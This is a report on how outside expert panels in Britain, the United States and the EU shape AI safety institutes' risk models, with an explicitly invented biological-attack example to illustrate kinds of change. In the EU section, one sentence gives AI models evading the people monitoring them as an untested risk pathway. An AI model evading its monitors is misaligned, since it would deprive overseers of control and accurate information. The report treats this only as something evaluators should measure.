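# How outside expert panels influence the risk assessments of AI safety institutes

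## What a risk model is and what outside experts can change in it

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI systems and assess their risks. Several take advice from outside panels, which are standing or temporary groups of experts, most of whom do not work for the body they advise. The British institute, for instance, has an advisory board with members from national security and machine learning, and the European Union has a scientific panel that can send formal warnings about AI models. A panel's advice can change what an institute believes about a danger, or only how the institute reviews, documents or presents that belief. It is hard for outsiders to tell which has happened, because an institute can thank its panel in print in either case.

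The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023. Now called the AI Security Institute and part of the Cabinet Office, it has a mission to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". Developers let it examine models before deployment under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a unit of the Commerce Department. Its budget is about an eighth of the British institute's, according to figures in Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Canada and Australia also have institutes. The EU's AI Office, a department of the European Commission, does comparable work and counts as an institute in this report.

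### Risk assessments and the models behind them

A risk assessment is a body's stated judgement of what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. The same three parts appear in a standard engineering definition. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, treated risk as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each line of the answer is a triplet made up of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its consequence *x*, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

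$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \dots, N$$

"On the Quantitative Definition of Risk" (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) criticizes the common shorthand "probability times consequence" because it can give a rare catastrophe and a frequent small accident the same value, although they are clearly different risks.

Many assessments contain no numbers. Paté-Cornell (2025) points out that qualitative assessments generally end in adjectives, describing a risk as "small" or bigger than some other risk. In November 2026 the AI Security Institute wrote to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, who read its conclusion to a parliamentary committee. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (*Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, The Straits Times). The conclusion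 describes a scenario and expresses its likelihood as "could" and its severity as "potentially significant consequences".

An institute derives a judgement of this sort from a risk model, which consists of causal pathways, assumptions, probabilities and thresholds. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) divides building a risk model into two jobs: mapping the pathways from a hazard to a harm, and estimating how likely and how severe each pathway is. An institute can do the mapping without the estimating. The pathway implied by the letter to Burnham is fairly easy to reconstruct: companies use AI to build their next models, people drop out of the process, capabilities advance faster than oversight, and harm follows. An outside expert could dispute one of those steps, or add one, without making or disputing any numerical estimate.

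Engineers have long used probabilistic risk assessment, a method that breaks an accident into chains of events and multiplies the probabilities along each chain. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, adapted this method to AI and have tried it mostly on cyberattacks. They combine the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes per year, the probability that an attempt gets through all the necessary steps, and the damage from a successful attack. They first estimate these factors for attackers with little or no help from AI, then estimate how much AI raises them, an increase called "uplift".

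### An invented example

The example below is invented, and its figures come from no real estimate. Suppose an institute believes that 200 people a year want to carry out a biological attack, that 1% of them try, and that 1% of those who try succeed. Then it expects 200 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.02 attacks a year, or one every fifty years on average. (It counts one attempt per person and leaves damage out, so this is a cut-down version of the four-factor product.)

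The institute now consults a panel and agrees to everything it proposes. First, the panel argues that help from AI systems doubles an attacker's chance of success, from 1% to 2%. Second, it argues that AI leads people to consider an attack when they would otherwise have thought it far too difficult, which increases the pool from 200 to 1,000. Third, it asks for a second reviewer to sign each report.

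| Stage | People who want to attack | Share who try | Share of attempts that succeed | Expected attacks a year | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the panel | 200 | 1% | 1% | 0.02 | |
| AI help doubles success | 200 | 1% | 2% | 0.04 | Parameter |
| AI also widens the pool | 1,000 | 1% | 2% | 0.2 | Structural |
| A second reviewer signs | 1,000 | 1% | 2% | 0.2 | Procedural |

The doubled success rate is a parameter change, meaning that a number or threshold in the risk model changes while the model's structure stays the same. Thresholds matter as much as probabilities here. If the institute alerts ministers whenever its estimate passes 0.1, and a panel persuades it to lower that threshold to 0.03, an estimate of 0.04 will trigger an alert even though nobody has learned anything new about attackers. Murray and colleagues give each factor a range as well as a best guess, and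 a panel that persuades an institute to widen a range has changed a parameter even if the best guess stays the same.

A structural change alters which pathways or causes the risk model contains, or how they combine. The wider pool of would-be attackers is a structural change because it adds a causal link. In the earlier model, AI affected only the attackers' success, but now it also affects how many would-be attackers there are. A new figure for the pool's size alone would ordinarily be a parameter change, since the calculation included that size from the start.

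The difference matters when someone uses the model to make a decision. Suppose the 1,000 were a police correction of an earlier miscount, unrelated to AI. The estimate would still be 0.2 attacks a year. If developers then added a safeguard that removed all help from AI, the pool would stay at 1,000 and only the success rate would fall back, leaving 0.1 attacks a year. On the panel's account, the pool would also shrink back to 200, leaving 0.02. The safeguard would therefore prevent 0.1 attacks a year in the first case and 0.18 in the second.

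Structural advice can also lower an estimate. The table applies the same rates to the 800 newcomers as to the original 200, but newcomers may well be less determined. If only 0.1% of them try, the institute has to treat them as a separate group, and the total falls from 0.2 to 0.04 + 0.016 = 0.056. Most real models are open to the same objection because they treat their parameters as independent, an assumption that Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. The number of possible correlations also grows quickly, from ten pairs with five parameters to forty-five with ten.

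The second signature is a procedural change, meaning one that affects how the institute makes, reviews, documents or presents an assessment without changing the risk model. It may still be useful, since a second reviewer might notice next year that one of the percentages is wrong. Correcting that percentage would be a parameter change with a procedural cause. Counting a panel's accepted recommendations would give the second signature the same weight as the wider pool, even though the signature alone doesn't change the model.

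### Where the lines blur

Nuclear regulators have needed a similar set of distinctions for decades. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, distinguishes uncertainty about parameter values, about which of several defensible modelling approaches to use, and about contributors to risk that the analysts left out. The choice of modelling approach sometimes changes the model's structure. For example, deciding whether a plant needs one pump or two in a given accident changes the model's logic, while deciding which formula to use for a component's failure probability leaves it unchanged. Drouin and colleagues also concede that some changes in a parameter's value subtly change the model's form, so there is no precise line between the two kinds of change.

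A structural change does not always change the result. The institute in the example could replace its single 1% success rate with a sequence of steps, each with its own probability, and find that the product is still 1%. Its estimate would stay at 0.02, but it could now ask how AI affects each step.

Whether a piece of advice is structural also depends on the model the institute already had. The panel's two arguments have counterparts in work on cyberattacks, where Jackson and colleagues list both better odds at individual steps and lower barriers for novices among the effects of AI. In one group of cyberattack models they describe, the number of attackers is already a quantity that AI can raise. An institute with such a model would respond to the argument about the pool of attackers by entering a larger number, which is a parameter change.

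The distinction matters because structural errors are harder for institutes to find than numerical ones. An analyst can test a doubtful probability by varying it and watching the result, but Drouin and colleagues note that this kind of test does not work in the same way for the logic structure. In the example, the institute could have tried every success rate from 0 to 100% without discovering that AI widens the pool. Critics of a famous reactor study raised an early form of this complaint, worrying less about the scenarios on the list than about those nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick granted the point and proposed an extra category, "other", with its own probability. This is a useful way to quantify the ignorance, but it doesn't identify the missing scenarios.

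An outsider with different knowledge can sometimes spot a scenario that the modellers missed. This is the best reason to expect panels to change a model's structure, and it probably applies more strongly to AI than to reactors. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) acknowledges that an exhaustive list of scenarios is very hard to write for a general-purpose technology. But modellers settle the structure before they estimate anything, and Jackson and colleagues warn that such choices are difficult to revisit, so a panel that first sees the model after the estimates are made is late for the stage where it could contribute most.

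### What institutes ask of panels

Some panels review a finished assessment, and how much they can change depends on how much the institute shows them. Reviewers shown only the figure of 0.02 can say that it looks low, but they need the calculation to see that it leaves out AI. A calculation of AI risk may rely on secret information. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the institute's founding document, argued for a state body partly because evaluations touching on national security require "very sensitive knowledge". That sensitivity could easily prevent outside reviewers from seeing the calculation.

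Other panels write the assessment themselves. For example, a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote the International AI Safety Report. They chose which pathways to include, so they had far more freedom over structure than any reviewer. But the institute may keep a different risk model. In a 2025 letter about the British institute, Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, cited the report when raising the possibility that risks will come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. The letter indicates that a minister found the report useful, but it is weak evidence that anyone at the institute revised a risk model because of it.

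In other cases, experts supply only the numbers. Murray and colleagues use a structured procedure to ask experts for a best guess and a range for each of the factors the modellers have already chosen. Experts in this position could double the success rate in the invented example, but they could hardly add a link between AI and the size of the pool unless the form had space to suggest one.

Other panels advise on strategy, such as which dangers an institute should study first or what staff it needs. They may never see a risk model, but their advice can still affect one indirectly, because an institute's priorities determine which models it builds. The AI Security Institute expects its list of risk domains to change as it gathers input from governments, society and national security. If a strategy panel gets an institute to assess a pathway it had ignored, that is a structural change. Moving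 staff from biology to cybersecurity counts as one only once it produces a different model.

The same person may do several of these jobs. Bengio led the international report and also sits on the AI Security Institute's advisory board, so if one of the institute's assessments reflected his views, that alone would not show that the board had influenced it.

### Three views of what panels do

One view is that outside panels change an institute's risk models, because their members know of causes and pathways that the institute's own staff have missed. A second is that panels mainly change procedure and lend authority, so the institute's reports are better documented and carry well-known names, but its estimates stay much the same. A third is that governments decide how much influence a panel has through whom they appoint, what they let the panel see and whether anyone must respond to its advice.

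## Advisory boards at the national AI safety institutes

The British institute's advisory board is slightly older than the institute. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chaired the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, announced the board in a progress report on 7 September 2023. The taskforce was then hiring researchers to test advanced AI models ahead of a summit at Bletchley Park that November. The government has since published so little about the board that its record would fit any of the three views of what panels do.

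### The first members of the British board

The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) named seven members and promised to announce others later.

| Member | Post in September 2023 | Government post? |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor at the Université de Montréal and scientific director of Mila, an AI institute | No |
| Paul Christiano | Co-founder of the Alignment Research Center, formerly of OpenAI | No |
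| Matt Collins | Deputy National Security Adviser | Yes |
| Anne Keast-Butler | Director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency | Yes |
| Alex van Someren | Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security | Yes |
| Helen Stokes-Lampard | General practitioner and chair of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges | No |
| Matt Clifford | Prime minister's joint representative for the summit and chair of ARIA, a public research funder | Yes |

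Clifford had already joined in August, according to UKTN (2023), and became the board's vice-chair. The Taskforce wanted AI researchers and security officials on the same board because several of the risks it was studying involved national security. For example, it worried that AI systems good at writing software could make cyberattacks worse, and that systems good at modelling biology could do the same for biological threats.

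Keast-Butler's agency knows a great deal about cyberattacks, but none of the board's seven members had an equivalent background in biological weapons, at least according to their biographies from the Taskforce. The Taskforce got that expertise from partner organisations. Its second progress report, published seven weeks after the first, named no new board members but listed eleven partners (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). They included Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, and Apollo Research, which was helping the Taskforce to understand how people might lose control of AI systems. If the Taskforce added a pathway to one of its risk models that autumn, the addition is at least as likely to have come from a partner as from the board. The two groups were also linked, since another partner, ARC Evals, was an offshoot of the research centre that Christiano had co-founded.

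### An external board with officials on it

The government called this an "External Advisory Board", although four of its seven members held government posts. "External" meant that the members did not work for the Taskforce, so the board still counts as an outside panel.

A good reason to put officials on such a board is that they may have secret information. In the invented example of biological attacks, the estimate that 200 people a year want to carry one out would probably come from intelligence agencies. A security official might know that the right figure is 400, and Bengio would have no way of knowing. But the official would be a poor check on the figure if their own agency had supplied it. Officials also use the institute's findings in their own work, so it may be hard to tell whether they are giving expert advice or asking for what they want as customers.

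Staff have also moved between GCHQ and the institute. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reports that Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, was the institute's interim director until he returned to GCHQ. GCHQ's view of a threat could therefore have reached the institute through Beaumont as well as through Keast-Butler, if she was still on the board by then. If a risk model changed as a result, outsiders would not be able to tell which of the two had influenced it.

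Two of the other members have changed jobs. Christiano is now head of AI safety at the American centre, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Clifford has taken a lobbying role at the AI company Anthropic. In a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee objected to his staying on at ARIA. It isn't clear from the public record whether either man still advises the British institute.

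### What is public about the board's work

The closest thing to a remit is a line in the September 2023 announcement, reprinted by Security on Screen, which said board members were to "share evidence-based advice in their respective areas of expertise". UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a ministerial statement made twelve days later, said they were to "guide and shape" the Taskforce's work.

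This sounds more like advice on strategy than review of finished assessments. Neither phrase gives the board a right to see an assessment or requires the institute to respond to its advice.

When the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the board moved with it. The UK government mentioned the move only briefly in the institute's founding document, where it also suggested that the institute could support a separate panel of "geographically diverse, multidisciplinary experts" to contribute to risk assessment and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). This work would have been much closer to the risk models than anything the board's known remit requires. The government listed the panel only as a possibility, among several ways to improve the exchange of information.

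In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, Hogarth named Bengio, Keast-Butler and Collins as examples of board members and thanked all the members for their support over the past year. By June 2026 the institute's website named only Bengio, again as an example. The number of named members had fallen from seven to three to one, but this may only be because the later descriptions are short. Hogarth's thanks suggest that the board was active in its first year, but they don't show what it did.

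The government does not appear to have published the board's terms of reference, minutes or current membership. Without them, outsiders can't check how often the board meets, whether it sees draft assessments, or whether the officials on it joined as individuals or as holders of their posts. If they joined as holders of their posts, the next director of GCHQ would presumably inherit a seat. IBTimes UK's *Britain's AI task force aims to tackle cybersecurity threats* supports both readings, since it says that members joined "in their individual capacity as a representative of their respective organisations".

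More is public about the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, published by the science department (DSIT), lists the start and end dates of his terms. The department's appointees must declare private interests. The department also had a policy on publishing the institute's findings. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written parliamentary answer, Camrose (2024), then a minister, promised to make them public "where it is appropriate", allowing for commercial secrets and national security. He made no separate promise about the board's advice.

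### British panels with public records

The Ministry of Defence has had an AI Ethics Advisory Panel since 2021 and publishes the panel's terms of reference, membership and minutes. According to the ministry, the panel brings together experts from defence, universities, industry and civil society several times a year to advise on the principles, policies and frameworks that the ministry uses for AI. The panel has no power to make decisions, and publishing its minutes doesn't make it independent of the ministry. Its chair is the ministry's second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants.

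The ministry keeps military secrets and still publishes minutes, so the sensitivity of the work cannot fully explain the institute's silence. In the institute's defence, a discussion of ethical principles is much easier to publish than a discussion of how an unreleased model performed in a test. That could justify heavily redacted minutes, or perhaps none at all, but it is a weak reason for withholding a list of members or a page describing their role.

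The ministry says the panel's expertise underpins its AI ethics principles. This is the ministry's own account, and it concerns the content of a policy, so it is little evidence of whether a panel can change an estimate of risk. In a June 2026 press release, *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*, the UK government promised a broader AI Expert Advisory Group for defence that would build on the ethics panel and include technical, ethical and operational specialists.

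The Government Digital Service (GDS) runs a newer panel on responsible AI, which first met on 2 March 2026 and has an independent chair and 14 external members. The published terms limit the panel to the government's overall approach to building AI responsibly and set the number of external members at 8 to 12, so either the panel exceeds its limit or the terms are out of date. Both documents are public, so outsiders can see the discrepancy. A former member of the advisory board at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, another government body, told The Record that the board kept minutes before the government closed the board.

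The AI Security Institute provides the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report and supports a panel that advises Bengio on the report's content. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the EU nominate the panel's representatives. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page lists them by country, including Canada's chief science adviser, Mona Nemer. The July 2025 version also has an entry for Australia, which had not yet nominated anyone. By contrast, the current membership of the institute's own advisory board is not public.

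### The institute's new leadership

The board's advice has gone to different people since 24 July 2026, when the government moved responsibility for the institute from the science department to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which includes the core functions of the Cabinet Office. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* describes the reorganisation that included this move. The government also created an AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, its former chief scientific adviser. Unlike the 2023 Taskforce, which had a similar name, it mainly promotes the use of AI in public services and the wider economy.

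Henry de Zoete became the institute's director in August. He had long advised the government on AI and helped set up the institute. Nate Burnikell, who had led the institute's research and evaluation teams, became chief strategy officer. Jade Leung, who had been chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September. She became the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to Vallance's Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

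These changes may have put the board closer to ministers, since the institute now sits near the prime minister. They may also have made it easier for the government to get advice without the board, because Leung can advise the institute and the Taskforce herself. The government did not mention the board when it announced the move or Leung's appointment, so it is unclear whether the new leadership consults the board on the same terms, or at all.

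Parliament has also had trouble reaching the institute. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026), a letter to de Zoete, Commons committee chair Liam Byrne complained that a request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute had then proposed a date during a parliamentary recess. Byrne's committee can make its complaints public, but outsiders would not know whether members of the advisory board have the same problem or excellent access.

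### Advice to the American centre

The American centre began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. In late September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications, as TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes. By mid-October the centre had its present name. For most of this time it has been part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that sets technical standards.

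The largest group around the centre is a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations, which NIST launched in 2024 to get outside help with measuring AI safety. It started with about 200 members and grew to about 280. In May 2026 NIST dropped "safety" from the consortium's name and said the group would now concentrate on "AI innovation and adoption" (The National, *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name*, 2026). The consortium was to continue only some of its earlier work.

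FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* lists six new task groups. Two of them, one on risks and impacts and one on chemical and biological security, are close enough to risk assessment that a member could plausibly propose a pathway the centre had missed. The other four cover testing, the science of measurement, the limitations of generative tools, and documentation. An outside organisation that improved a test in one of these four groups might change a number in a risk model once the centre ran it.

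NIST admits organisations with relevant technical abilities to the consortium on a "first-come, first-served" basis, whereas the British government chose seven named people for its board. The American method is more open, but nobody selects the experts most likely to find a gap in a model. It also makes sharing secrets harder, because a developer that lets the centre test an unreleased model would probably not want 280 other organisations to see the results. FedScoop found that NIST had published no records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, so its influence is about as hard to trace as the British board's.

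Government experts are much more closely involved in the tests. The centre convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, in which several federal agencies work on AI and national security. Evaluators from across government can take part in tests and regularly give feedback through the group, according to a press release from CAISI, as the centre was then known. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, often on models whose developers had reduced or removed the safeguards, and its agreements allow testing in classified settings. A biologist from another agency could, for example, tell the centre that a test leaves out a crucial step in making a weapon. Such advice could change a model's structure, but it comes from inside the government, so TRAINS is not an outside panel in the ordinary sense.

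Despite their different labels, the British and American arrangements both bring the government's own security experts into the advisory process. Britain seated some of its experts alongside Bengio and Christiano on a board called "external", while the United States put its experts in a separate interagency group. The British arrangement has the advantage of putting officials and independent researchers in the same meetings, where a researcher could question an official's assumptions.

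Congress has also created two advisory committees with broader jobs. The Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology reviews NIST's general policy, organisation, budget and programmes. The NIST director appoints its members, most of whom come from industry. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 created the National AI Advisory Committee to advise the president and the office that coordinates federal AI policy. The commerce secretary appoints its members from universities, companies, non-profits and federal laboratories.

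Either committee could influence which dangers the centre studies, but neither is responsible for checking the centre's risk estimates for a particular AI system. Federal law requires such committees to hold open meetings and keep public minutes, with exceptions for secret matters. Their advice is therefore easier to track than the consortium's, but the open meetings are an awkward place to discuss an unreleased model.

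### What survived the renamings

Transformer's sources said in July 2026 that the centre was still testing frontier models and doing research as it had under Biden. The consortium also survived, with a new purpose and without "safety" in its name. In June 2026, however, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. An outside expert may have changed one of those assessments since then, but nobody outside the government can compare the drafts or read the final version.

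The centre's leadership has been much less stable than its testing. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and Arvind Raman became acting director, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. An adviser who had persuaded the director in the spring would have had to persuade a new one in August. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relayed a report by The Information.

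These officials would report to the White House's science and cybersecurity chiefs, who had been helping to run the centre for six months. If the move goes ahead, advisers attached to NIST may need to persuade people who no longer work there. Even a successful adviser would have limited influence on what the government does because, according to Transformer, federal officials and AI companies have no legal duty to listen to the centre.

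| Body | Who appoints | Members | Remit | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute's External Advisory Board | The Frontier AI Taskforce recruited the first members | Seven in 2023, four of them with government posts | To "guide and shape" the work | Unknown | First seven names, but apparently no terms, minutes or current list |
| UK Ministry of Defence AI Ethics Advisory Panel | Ministry of Defence | Experts from defence, universities, industry and civil society | Advice and scrutiny on ethical AI | The ministry's AI principles, policies and frameworks | Terms, membership and minutes |
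| NIST AI consortium | NIST, first come, first served | About 280 organisations by May 2026 | AI measurement, innovation and adoption | Unknown | Task groups, but no meeting records as of May 2026 |
| TRAINS Taskforce | Convened by the American centre | Experts from federal agencies | AI and national security | Can take part in model tests | Its existence and general role |
| Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology | NIST director | Mostly people from industry | NIST's policy, organisation, budget and programmes | NIST's work in general | Open meetings and minutes by default |
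| National AI Advisory Committee | Commerce secretary | People from universities, companies, non-profits and federal laboratories | Advice to the president on national AI policy | No set role in model tests | Open meetings and minutes by default |

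## The European Union's scientific panel and its legal powers

The European Union's scientific panel has legal powers that the British and American advisers are not known to have. It can send the AI Office a formal warning about an AI model, which the office must then evaluate. It can also ask the European Commission to demand documents from the company behind the model. Both powers concern general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and include the models used in popular chatbots.

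Article 68 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, required the Commission to set up the panel. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) set detailed rules for it, and the Commission called for applicants in June 2025. The Commission appointed 60 experts on 1 June 2026, as it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

### Who sits on the panel

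The panel has 60 members, the most the rules allow. They serve two-year terms, which the European Commission can renew. At least four-fifths must be nationals of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, with no more than three from any of these countries. Based on the nationalities in the Commission's list of members, 49 are nationals of these countries, one more than the minimum. Every EU country has at least one national on the panel. Liechtenstein has none, which the rules allow if no suitable candidate applied.

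That leaves eleven members from elsewhere, including Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. The quota could exclude a well-qualified American in favour of a weaker European, but it depends on nationality, not workplace, so a Swede who works in California counts towards the European share.

The *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) required applicants to show expertise in at least one of eight areas. One was risk assessment, including risk modelling, and another was measuring the computing power that developers use to train models and setting thresholds for it. The Commission was therefore looking for at least some people who could criticise a risk model as well as the report based on it.

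Panel members cannot work for a company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one. Former employees can join, but applicants had to declare relevant jobs, consultancies and research funding from the previous five years. They also had to declare any current investment of more than €10,000 in a company with an interest in the panel's field, and any relevant interests of their spouse, parents or children. The Commission decides whether a declared interest amounts to a conflict. If it does, the Commission can reject the applicant or exclude them from certain discussions and votes. It publishes the members' declarations.

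The ban on current ties to AI companies removes the most obvious conflict of interest but also excludes the people who know most about unreleased models. The panel therefore depends heavily on the Commission to get information from those companies.

The members have nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, from Ireland, as chair and Nicolas Moës, from Belgium, as vice-chair. Under the regulation, the panel recommends candidates for these posts by a simple majority and the Commission appoints them.

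The Commission also has considerable control over the panel's routine work. The AI Office runs the panel's secretariat together with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The Commission chooses which members will do each task after consulting the chair, and the panel needs the secretariat's agreement to adopt its rules of procedure. But members must not take instructions from anyone, and they can start preparing a warning without a request from the AI Office. They may have to do so unpaid, because the Commission pays members only for tasks the AI Office has requested.

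The Advisory Forum is a separate body of 174 members from universities, civil society and industry, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). It advises on the AI Act more broadly, including on technical standards, but unlike the panel, it cannot issue formal warnings.

### How a qualified alert works

Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel can issue one of these warnings, called a "qualified alert", if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact.

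Suppose some members suspect that a fairly small model is helping inexperienced criminals break into hospital networks. The Commission has not classified it as a model with systemic risk. The members draft an alert, and at least 31 of the panel's 60 members must vote for it. The panel's rules of procedure may provide for voting by silence, in which members who raise no objection count as agreeing. If the panel used that method for alerts, it would probably reach 31 votes more easily.

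The alert must include a contact at the company, a description of the facts, the panel's reasons and any other information the panel considers relevant. It doesn't have to include a probability or an estimate of the damage.

The AI Office has two weeks after receiving a complete alert to decide whether to act. It can ask the panel for more information at any point before it decides, and the alert then doesn't count as complete until the panel has answered. The regulation doesn't limit how often the office can ask, so the decision could take much longer than two weeks.

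If the office decides not to act, it closes the alert, and the regulation does not require it to give the panel reasons. An alert guarantees only that the office will evaluate it. Recital 163, in the AI Act's explanatory preamble, describes a stronger arrangement in which alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations".

If the office does act, it must first inform the AI Board, which represents the member states. The secretariat then appoints a lead member, called a rapporteur, and two other panel members to advise the Commission on its measures. In the hospital example, the Commission would have several options:

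- **Request information.** Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can demand the company's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check that the company is complying with the law. The company risks a fine if its answer is incorrect or misleading.
- **Designate the model.** Under Article 52 of the AI Act, it can classify the model as posing systemic risk even though the model is small. The company would then have to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks, as the Future of Life Institute explains in *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). After six months the company could ask the Commission to reconsider, but only for new reasons.
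- **Evaluate the model.** Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can test it after consulting the Board. The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code, and can appoint panel members to do the testing.
- **Request changes.** If an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the company to reduce it. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

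The AI Office can investigate systemic risks only in models already classified as having systemic risk. It can evaluate other models only to check whether the company is complying with the law, and only if the documents are not enough. The Commission would therefore probably designate the invented hospital model as having systemic risk before having the office test it.

Article 52 mentions designation after an alert on the first ground, concrete risk, but not after one on the second, that the model meets the conditions for classification. The omission is odd because the second ground is about classification, and because Recital 113, reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, presents alerts as a way to find models that the Commission may need to classify. It probably makes little difference, since the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative.

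The detailed rules for evaluations, including those for selecting outside experts, have been in force only since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

### How the panel asks for information

The panel cannot itself demand documents from a company, but its rapporteur for a task can ask the Commission to do so if at least a third of the members approve (20 if all 60 seats are filled). The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary.

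The AI Office again has two weeks to decide after receiving a complete request. It weighs the panel's need against the company's trade secrets and can refuse, but here it must give the panel its reasons. It must also report regularly to the Board on the requests and its decisions. A refused request is therefore better documented than a closed alert, although an alert needs eleven more votes than a request.

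Even after a successful request, only the rapporteur and the two contributors may see the documents, for a limited time, and they must not disclose confidential information. If the panel later voted on an alert based on those documents, at least 28 of the 31 votes needed would have to come from members who had not read them and who relied on what their three colleagues were allowed to tell them. This protects trade secrets, but it is a poor way to find a missing pathway, because the member most likely to notice it may not be among the three.

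Members who prepare an alert on their own initiative may also have to wait for the Commission to appoint a rapporteur, because only an officially appointed rapporteur can request information. They can gather some evidence more easily through a public hearing with companies or other interested groups. If three members want a hearing, the chair can ask the secretariat to organise it.

### Which powers could change a risk model

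Alerts and information requests start procedures, but the AI Office could evaluate an alert, demand documents and close the case without changing any of its beliefs about AI. The reasons given in an alert might still persuade the office that it had overlooked a way AI could cause harm, and an evaluation might let it measure something it had only guessed at.

The panel's ordinary advice bears more directly on risk models. Under Article 68, the panel advises on how to classify models and contributes to methods for evaluating their capabilities. For example, it could tell the AI Office that a hacking test is too easy and overstates a model's abilities. Using a harder test would change a number in the risk model. The panel could also point out that the office tests whether a model can attack a network but never whether it can evade the people monitoring it. Adding evasion to the office's account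 of how an attack succeeds would change the structure of the risk model.

Advice on classification can change either a parameter of the Commission's assessment or its structure. Besides computing power, the Commission can consider how many people use a model, how autonomously it works and which tools it has access to. An expert would change a parameter by persuading the Commission that a model had twice as many users as previously thought. If the expert persuaded the Commission to consider a cause of risk that its criteria left out, the change would be structural.

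| Power | Approval by the panel | What the AI Office must do | Most direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on classification | Depends on the panel's rules of procedure | No stated duty to reply | Parameter or structural |
| Advice on evaluation methods | Depends on the panel's rules of procedure | No stated duty to reply | Parameter or structural |
| Qualified alert | 31 of 60 members | Decide within two weeks of a complete alert | Procedural |
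| Request for information | 20 of 60 members | Decide within two weeks of a complete request and explain any refusal | Procedural |

The AI Office faces firm deadlines when the panel uses its powers to start procedures, but neither Article 68 nor the regulation obliges the office to answer advice that could change its models, such as a critique of its tests. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except those that would reveal trade secrets, other confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests. Outsiders should therefore be able to compare at least some of the advice with what the office does later, which they cannot do for the British board.

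### The computing threshold as an example

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk, if training it took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (ten trillion trillion basic calculations). The legislators used the amount of computation as a rough substitute for a direct measure of ability. In Recital 111 they called the figure an "initial threshold" and said that it should change as technology did.

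The provider of a model above the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and the presumption leaves it to the provider to argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold, but it then has to make the case itself, using other evidence that the model is capable or influential enough.

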